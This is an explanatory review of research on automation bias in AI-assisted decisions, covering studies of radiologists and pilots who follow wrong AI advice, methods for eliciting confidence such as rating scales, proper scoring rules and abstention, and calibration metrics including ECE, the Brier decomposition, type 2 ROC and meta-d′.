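# User confidence in AI-assisted decisions: how to measure it, and whether more AI information lowers it

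## Automation bias and the kinds of user confidence

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a suggestion, a warning or a risk estimate and leaves the decision to them. Radiologists use such tools to read scans, pilots use them to monitor engines, and physicians now ask chatbots diagnostic questions. This works well if people accept the tool's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, but they often fail to reject wrong advice. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contradictory evidence, including one's own correct judgement. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described pilots who used automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information.

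The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the tool gave no prompt. Skitka measured both in one experiment, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. In 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

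Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid helped on the other 88 events. A tool can therefore raise a person's average accuracy while causing errors that the person would not have made alone.

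### How large the effect can be

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The 11 inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for the 11 readers with moderate experience, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the five very experienced readers. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that made an image look worse than it was.

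The researchers simulated the system by fixing its suggestions in advance, and the radiologists believed that software had produced them. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of tools in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists never read without suggestions, so 79.7% is their accuracy with correct suggestions and does not directly measure how they would have done alone. The gap of 60 percentage points combines the accuracy they gained from correct suggestions with the accuracy they lost to wrong ones, and the design cannot separate the two.

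Two smaller studies include the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of cases as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. Experience seems to have protected completely against this commission error, although each percentage rests on only 30 readings.

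Experience offered much less protection against omission errors. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, on a commercial AI tool. They read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases with the tool six weeks later. On the cancers that the tool failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, however, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers deliberately built the test set so that the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, so the size of the drop does not carry over to an ordinary clinic. Still, the results suggest that automation bias can affect experienced readers, who may reject a bad suggestion but look less carefully where the tool has flagged nothing.

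Researchers also use two broader terms that describe the outcome regardless of its cause. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. The older literature on automation calls roughly the same things "misuse" and "disuse", and Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives an industrial example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

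Underreliance is harder to see, because a person who ignores good advice often just looks independent. A trial that Sánchez reviews may be an example. In it, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

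### Four things that studies run together

A trained reader may give up a correct judgement because they were unsure of it, or because they were more confident in the machine. These are two different kinds of confidence, and the research literature deals with at least four things that need separate names.

Suppose a doctor finds a small nodule on a chest scan and judges it harmless. An AI tool has also marked it as harmless. Each row of the table gives an event that could change one of the doctor's attitudes while leaving the others about the same.

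| What changes | The question behind it | An event that could change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decision confidence | How likely is it that my reading of this scan is right? | An old scan turns up and shows the same nodule, unchanged for years |
| Self-confidence | How good am I at reading chest scans? | An audit shows that the doctor missed more nodules last year than colleagues did |
| Confidence in the AI | How likely is it that the tool's output is right? | A colleague reports that the tool often misses one rare kind of tumour |
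| Satisfaction | Am I content with the tool, and with how I reached the decision? | An update cuts the wait for a suggestion from a minute to a second |

After the audit, the doctor may be less confident in their own ability but just as sure about this scan, because the old image is conclusive. A doctor may be pleased with the faster software without expecting it to be more accurate than before. Users can be satisfied with the tool or with the decision, and researchers measure these with different questions.

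Decision confidence and confidence in the AI are the hardest pair to keep apart. On a single scan with two possible answers, they are logically tied, so if the doctor and the tool agree, doubting one answer means doubting the other. They separate over many scans, where confidence in the AI becomes an expectation about the tool's output in general. That expectation is close to trust, which Lee and See define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty. They treat reliance as a behaviour. Workload, lack of time and self-confidence can each keep a person who trusts a tool from relying on it, so a high trust score does not prove reliance.

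A low confidence score does not prove that users will reject an aid's mistakes either. Skitka asked the students how often the monitoring aid had given correct instructions. Their average estimate was about 82%, when the true figure was 94%, so a survey of their confidence in the aid would have suggested that they were mildly sceptical of it. They still followed its instructions in roughly two out of three cases where it was wrong.

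Published studies often fail to separate these kinds of confidence. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 experiments with clinicians and found only five that measured attitudes, actions and performance together. Their review puts confidence in the AI and confidence in one's own AI-assisted decision into a single category, which covers eight studies. Descriptions of the mammography experiment also differ. Dratsch and colleagues list among their measures the readers' confidence in their own BI-RADS ratings, which sounds like decision confidence. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reported that inexperienced readers rated their own assessment skills at a median of two out of ten, which would be self-confidence. The two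 descriptions are not interchangeable, because a reader can have a low opinion of their own skill and still be quite sure about an easy image.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues used a cleaner design in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. They had 295 people judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face was shown with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, that was right half the time. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from one to five, and a separate questionnaire recorded their general attitude to AI. Among those told the guidance came from an AI, people with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those told it came from people, trust in humans made no such difference. However, the questionnaire asked about AI in general, not about confidence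 in the particular guidance on the screen.

### What confidence does to a decision

Confidence matters because people act on it. A doctor who doubts their own ability is more likely to open the tool. Once the tool makes a suggestion, confidence in the AI affects whether the doctor checks it, and decision confidence affects whether the doctor overrides it. Any remaining doubt determines whether the doctor asks a colleague for a second opinion. If a wrong suggestion has made the doctor more confident, they may skip that last safeguard.

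The classic account of these choices comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. An operator whose trust is 7 and self-confidence is 5, on the same ten-point scale, leaves the automatic controller on. If a fault then cuts trust to 4, below self-confidence, the operator takes over by hand. The operator also takes over if trust stays at 7 and practice raises self-confidence to 8, so reliance can fall even when the person thinks no worse of the machine.

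The idea grew out of experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, in which operators could run the controls themselves or hand them to automatic controllers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault affected trust over several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's own leaning towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Because operators differ in this leaning, the tipping point is not exactly zero for everyone. Operators also monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it.

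Later findings mostly support the view that people with more confidence in themselves are less likely to follow wrong advice. The inexperienced radiologists rated their confidence in themselves at two out of ten and in the supposed AI at nine, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and they were the group most misled by wrong suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians with higher self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, draw the same conclusion from earlier reviews, but add that people who are very sure of their own judgement may rely too much on a system that happens to agree with them.

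The account also has limits. Lee's operators could see within minutes whether the plant was running well, whereas a radiologist may not learn for years, or ever, that a reading was wrong. And some automation bias seems to involve no weighing of confidence. The students in the flight simulation knew that their gauges were perfect and that the aid was not, so comparing the two should have led them to rely on the gauges. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that the errors had more to do with effort and attention than with what the students believed about the aid. The account fits omission errors even less well, because the user has no advice to weigh when the aid stays silent.

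Within those limits, a change in confidence changes what people do. Whether that is welcome depends on how well their confidence matches their accuracy, which is called calibration. A reader who is 90% sure but right only 60% of the time has good reason to become less sure. If a reader is right 90% of the time but only 60% sure, losing more confidence would lead them to seek needless second opinions and abandon good judgements for bad advice.

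Does more information from an AI, or longer engagement with it, make people less confident, and in which of these senses? When confidence does fall, is that good or bad, given how accurate the person is?

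## Ways of asking people how sure they are

Whether researchers find that an AI tool lowers people's confidence depends partly on how they measure it. Most ask people directly for a rating or a percentage. Others pay people to state their confidence honestly, or infer it from behaviour such as declining to answer or asking for help. These methods can give different results for the same person because they measure different things.

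### Ratings and percentages

A Likert rating is a choice among ordered points, usually five or seven. For the doctor examining the lung nodule scan, a good item would be "How confident are you that your reading of this scan is correct?", answered from 1 ("not at all confident") to 7 ("very confident"). The item takes seconds to answer and requires no understanding of probability. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, measured the change in confidence as the difference between seven-point ratings given before and after the advice.

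Such ratings predict how often people adopt an AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from one to five before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time after a rating of one and 35.9% of the time after a rating of five.

A confidence rating has no unit, so researchers cannot compare it directly with accuracy. Suppose a doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and gives an average rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, which makes the doctor look slightly underconfident, while measuring how far 5 lies along the way from 1 to 7 gives 67%. But the doctor may have meant "almost certain", and another doctor who felt exactly as sure might have circled a 6. Researchers can still use ratings to compare randomly assigned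 groups, or to compare a person's answers with each other. To compare confidence with accuracy, they can ask for a probability, because about 80% of the answers that a person gives with 80% confidence should be right.

Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, used a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain", reasoning that people find it easier to express confidence in words than in numbers. Their 458 participants classified images, and average certainty was 3.34 without AI advice and 3.55 with it. Participants with advice were also more accurate, so the averages alone don't show whether certainty rose by more or less than the gain in accuracy justified.

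Ratings can also change while accuracy stays the same. *Confidence increases with number of alternatives in a digit categorization task* reports an experiment in which people identified digits in noisy images, choosing among two, four or eight options. The researchers adjusted the noise so that participants were right about 64% of the time in every condition. Average confidence rose from 1.88 with two options to 2.43 with eight. Perhaps participants were rating how much better they had done than chance, since 64% is much further above chance with eight options than with two.

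A percentage scale gives answers a clear unit if the question defines the number as a probability. A good question is "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that your answer is correct?" In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used a scale from 0 to 100 but asked "How confident are you about your answer?" Someone who answers 60 may mean a 60% chance of being correct, or just "fairly confident".

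The lowest point on the scale should depend on how likely a guess is to be right. If a question has two possible answers, a person who knows nothing will be right half the time, so many researchers start the scale at 50%. With four options, the guessing rate is 25%. If the scale starts at zero, a rating of 20% on a yes-or-no question could mean that the person thinks the other answer is more likely, or that they have no idea. Starting at the guessing rate removes that ambiguity but leaves people no way to report that they now think they were wrong, which they may well want to do after accepting a suggestion too quickly. For open questions, where a blind guess is almost never right, the scale should start at zero.

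### Ranges for quantities

Many decisions concern an amount, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. An exact guess will nearly always be wrong, so researchers can set a probability and ask for a range: "Give a lowest and a highest number of days, so that you are 90% sure the true number lies between them." They record how wide each range is and, over many questions, how often the ranges contain the true number. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain it nine times in ten.

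The width of the range a person gives is easy to misinterpret. A doctor who answers "0 to 365 days" will almost always be right, but the range is too wide to be useful. A narrow range may come from knowledge or from overconfidence, and we can only tell which by comparing ranges with the true values. When people receive more information, their confidence can even appear to rise when measured by ranges and fall when measured by ratings, or the reverse.

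The alternative is to fix the range and ask how likely it is to contain the correct value. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), participants estimated a probability and then stated how confident they were that their estimate was within three percentage points of the correct value. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used the same approach with people who had just talked to a chatbot. In one task, participants decided how much money to send to another person. They then reported how certain they were that their best decision was within ten cents of the amount they had chosen, and how certain they were that the right amount was above $1.50. Someone who sends $2 could be sure that the right amount is above $1.50 but very unsure that it is within ten cents of $2, so how sure people say they are depends on the range they are asked about.

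That study also shows a limit of every method that compares confidence with the truth. The best amount to send depends on a person's own preferences, so no outside fact could prove a participant wrong. The researchers therefore paid only for accurate guesses about what other participants had chosen, not for reporting confidence honestly.

### Paying for an honest answer

People who aren't paid for accuracy may exaggerate their confidence to look competent. Economists address this with a scoring rule, a formula that sets a person's payment from the probability they stated and the outcome. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) defines a proper rule as one under which people maximise their expected payment by reporting what they really believe.

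The quadratic rule is a common example. Suppose a person can earn at most one dollar. The researcher counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, and subtracts the result from the dollar. The table applies this rule to someone who believes they have a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Expected payment at a true belief of 70% |
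|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75¢ | 75¢ | 75¢ |
| 60% | 84¢ | 64¢ | 78¢ |
| 70% | 91¢ | 51¢ | 79¢ |
| 80% | 96¢ | 36¢ | 78¢ |
| 100% | 100¢ | 0¢ | 70¢ |

People maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they actually believe. If someone believes the probability is 0.7 and reports *r*, their expected payment in dollars is 0.7 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + 0.3 × [1 − *r*²], which simplifies to 0.79 − (*r* − 0.7)². This is highest when *r* is 0.7. The same holds for every other belief, with that belief in place of 0.7.

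Squaring is essential because without it, people could expect to earn more by exaggerating. Suppose the researcher paid the stated percentage in cents for a right answer and the rest of the dollar for a wrong one. Someone who is 70% sure would expect to earn 58 cents by saying 70%, but 70 cents by saying 100%.

The quadratic rule gives people little reason to think carefully, because misstating a belief by ten points costs only a cent in the example. A cautious person may also state 50% to collect a certain 75 cents, although the honest report would earn slightly more on average. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that an honest 70% earns a 91% chance if the answer is right and a 51% chance if it is wrong. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs*, that version still assumes that people value the prize equally whether their answer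 is right or wrong.

Matching-probability methods replace the formula with a choice between two bets. A good item is "What is the lowest chance of winning the prize at which you would choose a lottery over a bet on your own answer?" The person states a percentage from 0 to 100, and a computer draws another at random. If the computer's number is higher, the person plays a lottery with that percentage chance of winning the prize. Otherwise, they win the prize if their answer is right.

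The person who believes their answer has a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 70%. If they state 90% and the computer draws 80%, they bet on their own answer when they could have had a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. If they state 50% and the computer draws 60%, they get a 60% lottery instead of a bet that they think has a 70% chance. The main difficulty is explaining the procedure to participants, who may not understand or trust it.

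Any payment for confidence can also distort people's answers. Under the quadratic rule above, a participant can collect the full dollar by picking an obviously wrong option and stating 0% confidence in it. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) analyses this distortion and shows how, for some kinds of problem, variants of the matching method let researchers truthfully tell participants that they will earn most by choosing the best answer and then reporting their real confidence.

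Paying people for their confidence reports may not be worth the trouble. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) describes an experiment that did not pay for these reports, partly because earlier participants had varied theirs to protect themselves against a bad outcome. It cites one comparison in which unpaid reports did as well as those paid under the quadratic rule, and another in which they did better.

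For choices without a correct answer, *measuring decision confidence* proposes a way to use incentives without mentioning confidence. People set the probability of receiving each of two options, and a split of 90 to 10 indicates more confidence than a split of 55 to 45. But someone with even a slight preference could reasonably put 100% on the preferred option, which would look like certainty.

### Abstention and other behaviour

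Researchers can also let people decline to answer, and count how often they do. A good item is "Type your answer or choose 'I don't know'. A right answer earns ten cents, a wrong answer loses ten cents, and 'I don't know' changes nothing." Marcoccia and colleagues used these payments in some of their experiments on film trivia. A person who cares only about the money should answer when their confidence is above 50%, because the possible gain and loss are equal. If a wrong answer cost thirty cents, the threshold would rise to 75%.

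Abstention shows only whether a person's confidence is above or below a threshold, so it doesn't distinguish 5% from 45%. If wrong answers carry no penalty, there is no threshold, and "I don't know" may reflect honesty, boredom or modesty as much as doubt. Scoring free-text answers also takes judgement. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blanks, admissions of ignorance and random typing as abstentions, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. An "I don't know" button would at least separate doubt from a skipped question.

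Asking for help is another sign of doubt. A good item for the doctor would be "Do you want a colleague to read this scan before you decide?", with a drawback to saying yes, such as a delay. Researchers learn little from requests for help that have no drawback. In an event-planning task in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants requested free AI advice for 81% of events. They asked more often when they had less confidence in themselves, and also when they had more confidence in the AI, so researchers can't tell from a request alone which of the two changed. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) asked people what percentage of their bonus they would give up to receive the AI's suggestions, but the question was hypothetical.

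Whether people follow the AI's advice is an even less direct sign of how sure they are. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 between people's rated trust in an AI and how often their decisions agreed with it. This may be partly because people who agree with a suggestion would often have given the same answer without it.

### When to ask

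Prospective confidence, which people report before a task, helps to explain who seeks advice. A good item is "How likely is it that you will classify the next image correctly?" People who have not yet seen the image can judge only from their beliefs about their own ability and the task, so the answer is close to self-confidence.

To measure how advice changes a person's decision confidence, researchers need to ask for it after an unaided first answer and again after the advice. The difference can mislead if the person changes their mind. Suppose the doctor first judges the nodule harmless with 60% confidence, sees the AI's suggestion, and switches to "suspicious" with 70% confidence. Decision confidence has risen by ten points, but the doctor's belief that the nodule is harmless has fallen from 60% to 30%. Both results are correct, and a study that reports only one can seem to contradict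 a study that reports the other.

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice may also change how they use it. Spillner and colleagues had 298 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with AI suggestions that were wrong in four of 15 cases. Participants who had to answer first accepted wrong suggestions more often than those who saw the suggestions immediately. They note that an earlier experiment found the opposite, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the task. Using a separate group without AI for comparison avoids the problem, but it provides only a group average, not a baseline for each person.

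Researchers can ask people at the end of a session how many items they got right. Taudien and colleagues asked participants how many of 100 images they had classified correctly, and paid a dollar for an estimate within five of the true number. The question is easy to understand, and researchers can compare the answer directly with the person's accuracy, but they can't tell from it which images the person doubted. People also tend to be less overconfident about such totals than about their answers to single items, so researchers should not treat the two as the same measure.

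### Confidence in what?

A confidence question that seems clear can have several meanings when people have worked with an AI. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants "How confident were you in planning this event?" Many who requested advice submitted plans that closely matched the AI's text. Such a person might answer 6 out of 7 because the finished plan was good, or 2 because they could not have written it alone. The past tense is also ambiguous, because "were you" could refer to how the person felt while working or what they think of the result now.

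For their second experiment, the researchers reworded the item "for added clarity", adding a phrase that identified the event in question. The new version makes clear which event people should think about but still leaves open whose planning they are rating. Three separate questions would do better:

- "How likely is it that the plan you submitted contains every essential step?"
- "How likely is it that you could write such a plan without AI?"
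- "How likely is it that the AI's plan contained every essential step?"

Answers to separate questions about confidence can still be closely related. Colombatto and colleagues also asked about confidence in the AI's information and about confidence in working with the AI, and the two ratings correlated at 0.77 before the task and 0.82 after it. The researchers merged them for the analysis. Participants who had not used the AI had to imagine using it, so their ratings of it were guesses.

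The same question can also measure confidence in different things before and after AI advice. When people are first asked "How likely is it that your answer is correct?", they rate a judgement they made alone, but after the advice they rate an answer that the AI may have shaped. If their confidence rises, they may have become surer of their own judgement, or they may just be relying on an AI they consider more capable.

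### How asking changes the decision

Asking people how sure they are can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Psychologists call this reactivity, and several experiments have tested it directly.

*Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 28 people judged whether orange or blue covered more of a rectangle. After each judgement, they either rated their confidence from one to four or pressed a number chosen by the computer. They were right 82% of the time in rounds with confidence ratings and 79% in the others, and typically took 1.74 seconds to decide, compared with 1.52. A model of their response times suggested that the ratings had made them wait for more evidence. *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025)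 used a similar task and found that rating confidence slowed decisions in both 97 healthy people and 94 patients with depression, but improved accuracy only in the healthy group.

Asking people how sure they are can make their decisions less accurate if they have to answer while deciding. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), students judged which of two briefly flashed squares contained more dots. Their accuracy was 79.2% when they only chose a side and 79.8% when they rated their confidence afterwards. It fell to 71.3% when they gave both judgements at once, using four buttons that ran from "definitely left" to "definitely right". It is unknown whether the same drop occurs when people have time to study a decision, but asking for the decision first is an easy precaution.

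The wording of the question may also matter. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) gave people 12 reasoning puzzles and asked a question after each one, with different questions for different groups. Average scores hardly differed between the groups. However, the gap in scores between people who had expected to do well and those who had expected to do badly was wider when the question contained the word "confident", even when it was about the colour of two squares rather than the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the word reminds people of what they already believe about their ability.

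A follow-up experiment replaced "How confident are you" with "How likely is it" and found that the gap did not widen significantly. But the difference between the two wordings was not significant either, so this is weak evidence that "likely" fixes the problem. Responses to the "confident" wording also tracked right and wrong answers more closely.

Reactivity can help some people and harm others, so comparing average scores may miss it. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), a review of this research, recommends running an experiment both with and without the confidence question. It also describes a study in which people who rated their confidence during a task judged their overall performance less accurately at the end. None of the randomised tests above involved AI advice, but the film-trivia experiments suggest that the problem may arise in studies of AI advice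 too. Participants without AI or payments abstained on 17% of questions in a study that asked for confidence, and on 32% in a later study that did not.

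## Scoring confidence against accuracy

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. A person can have good calibration and poor sensitivity, or the reverse, so researchers need a score for each.

### Calibration

The simplest score is mean confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. If a doctor reads 100 scans with an average confidence of 85% and gets 80 right, the score is +5 percentage points, which means the doctor is overconfident. A negative score means underconfidence.

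Because this score is an average, opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose the doctor states 90% confidence on half the scans and 60% on the other half, but is right on 75% of the scans in each half. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the score is zero, although the doctor was 15 points overconfident on half the scans and 15 points underconfident on the rest.

A calibration curve shows how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plot the share correct in each group against its average confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Fleming and Lau (2014) note in *How to measure metacognition* that people's curves typically fall below that line, which means they are overconfident.

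The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the curve to the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (nⱼ / N) × |fⱼ − cⱼ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nⱼ is the number in group j, fⱼ is their mean confidence and cⱼ is the share that were correct. For the doctor in the last example, the ECE is 15 points. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the ECE doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. It also depends on how researchers group the answers, and it is unreliable when a group is small. For example, someone who is 90% sure of each of five answers might get 80% or 100% of them right, but can't get exactly 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated person will appear to be at least ten points off.

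### Good calibration with no sensitivity, and the reverse

Fleming and Lau give an example of someone with good sensitivity and bad calibration. This person, here called Ann, answers 60% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, stating 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every wrong one. If Ben also gets 60% right but states 60% confidence every time, he is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check.

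| Score | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence minus proportion correct | +26 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 38 points | 0 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve (1 is perfect sensitivity, 0.5 is none) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.240 |

Ann's problem is easier to fix, because anyone who knew her habits could read 90% as "right" and 80% as "wrong". Ben's answers don't contain that information. Li and Steyvers (2025) make the same distinction for AI systems in *Beyond Accuracy*. Developers can often correct a system's calibration after training by rescaling its confidence, but they typically have to change the model or its training to improve its sensitivity.

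The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, the same quantity that the quadratic payment rule subtracts from a participant's dollar. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score has three parts, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) calls uncertainty, reliability and resolution:

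Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

- Uncertainty is c × (1 − c), where c is the overall proportion correct. It equals the score that people would get by always stating their average accuracy, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out.
- Reliability is Σ (nⱼ / N) × (fⱼ − cⱼ)². Despite its name, it measures calibration error, so lower is better.
- Resolution is Σ (nⱼ / N) × (cⱼ − c)². It is high when the share of correct answers differs a lot between confidence levels.

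For Ann, the three parts are 0.24, 0.262 and 0.24. For Ben, they are 0.24, 0 and 0. Ben's confidence is useless for finding mistakes, but he gets the better score because Ann loses slightly more through bad calibration (0.262) than she gains through perfect resolution (0.24). Reporting only the total hides this trade-off.

The uncertainty term causes another problem for studies of AI. If an AI tool raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16, so the Brier score can improve even if people are no better at judging their own answers. Resolution is also flawed because, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains, it ignores whether people are more confident in their right answers or their wrong ones. Someone who gave every wrong answer a 100% chance of being right and every right answer a 0% chance would get the highest possible resolution.

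### The type 2 ROC curve

Researchers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to measure sensitivity alone. A type 1 curve shows how well a doctor tells suspicious nodules from harmless ones. A type 2 curve shows how well the doctor's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose the doctor reads 100 scans, gets 80 right and rates their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high.

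| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 4 |
| Medium | 24 | 6 |
| Low | 16 | 10 |

Researchers first treat only "high" as confident, which covers 50% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. They then include "medium", which raises the shares to 80% and 50%. They plot each pair as a point on a graph, with wrong answers on the horizontal axis and right answers on the vertical. They then join the points to the bottom-left and top-right corners and measure the area under the line (AUC), which is 0.695 here.

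That area is also the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, with the same spread, Li and Steyvers give a shortcut:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the gap between mean confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76.

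The AUC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so it works for verbal scales as well as percentages, but it can't detect bad calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person gets a perfect AUC of 1 despite being almost certain of every wrong answer.

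The AUC also requires each person to have both right and wrong answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) used a six-question final test and had to exclude 64 of the 146 participants in the group without AI because they got every question right or every question wrong. If an AI tool makes perfect scores more common, more people will be excluded, and those who remain may not be typical.

Finally, Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using data from six large experiments and found that the AUC rose strongly as tasks became easier. A difference in AUC between two groups may therefore reflect how well they did the task rather than how well they judged their own answers.

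### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

Meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") is an attempt to solve that problem. It builds on d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The doctor's hit rate is the share of suspicious nodules they call suspicious, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless nodules they call suspicious. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A hit rate of 84% gives about 1 and a false-alarm rate of 16% gives about −1, so d′, the first value minus the second, is about 2.

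The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each scan gives the doctor an impression of some strength, and that the doctor answers "suspicious" when the impression passes a threshold. An ideal observer would base confidence on the same impression, and be surer the further it was from the threshold. The theory can therefore predict the ideal observer's type 2 curve for any d′ and threshold. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's actual confidence ratings.

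The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures metacognitive efficiency. If the doctor's d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating.

The ratio and the AUC can rank two models differently. Servajean and Servajean tested the confidence of language models on several tasks. Mistral-Medium-2508 had a higher ratio but a lower AUC when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative. DeepSeek's higher d′ had raised its AUC.

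Like the AUC, meta-d′ can't detect bad calibration, and it was designed for tasks with two possible answers. When d′ is close to zero, the ratio meta-d′/d′ can take extreme values. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person for studies that compare individuals, and warns that mixing different conditions can distort the results. Even with 400 answers, the ratio's day-to-day reliability was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the reliability of average confidence was above 0.86.

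### Why results must be split by whether the AI was right

None of these scores shows how people's confidence changes when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its users are right on 90% of those 80 but only 20% of the other 20. Suppose also that their confidence hardly differs between the two groups of cases.

| | Cases | Users' correct answers | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
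|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80 | 72 (90%) | 80.5% | −9.5 points |
| AI wrong | 20 | 4 (20%) | 78% | +58 points |
| All cases | 100 | 76 (76%) | 80% | +4 points |

Users are underconfident on most cases, where the AI is right, and extremely overconfident where it is wrong. These errors partly cancel, so the overall figure shows only slight overconfidence. Lowering users' confidence by four points on every case would remove the overall error, but would leave them 54 points overconfident where the AI is wrong and make them more underconfident where it is right.

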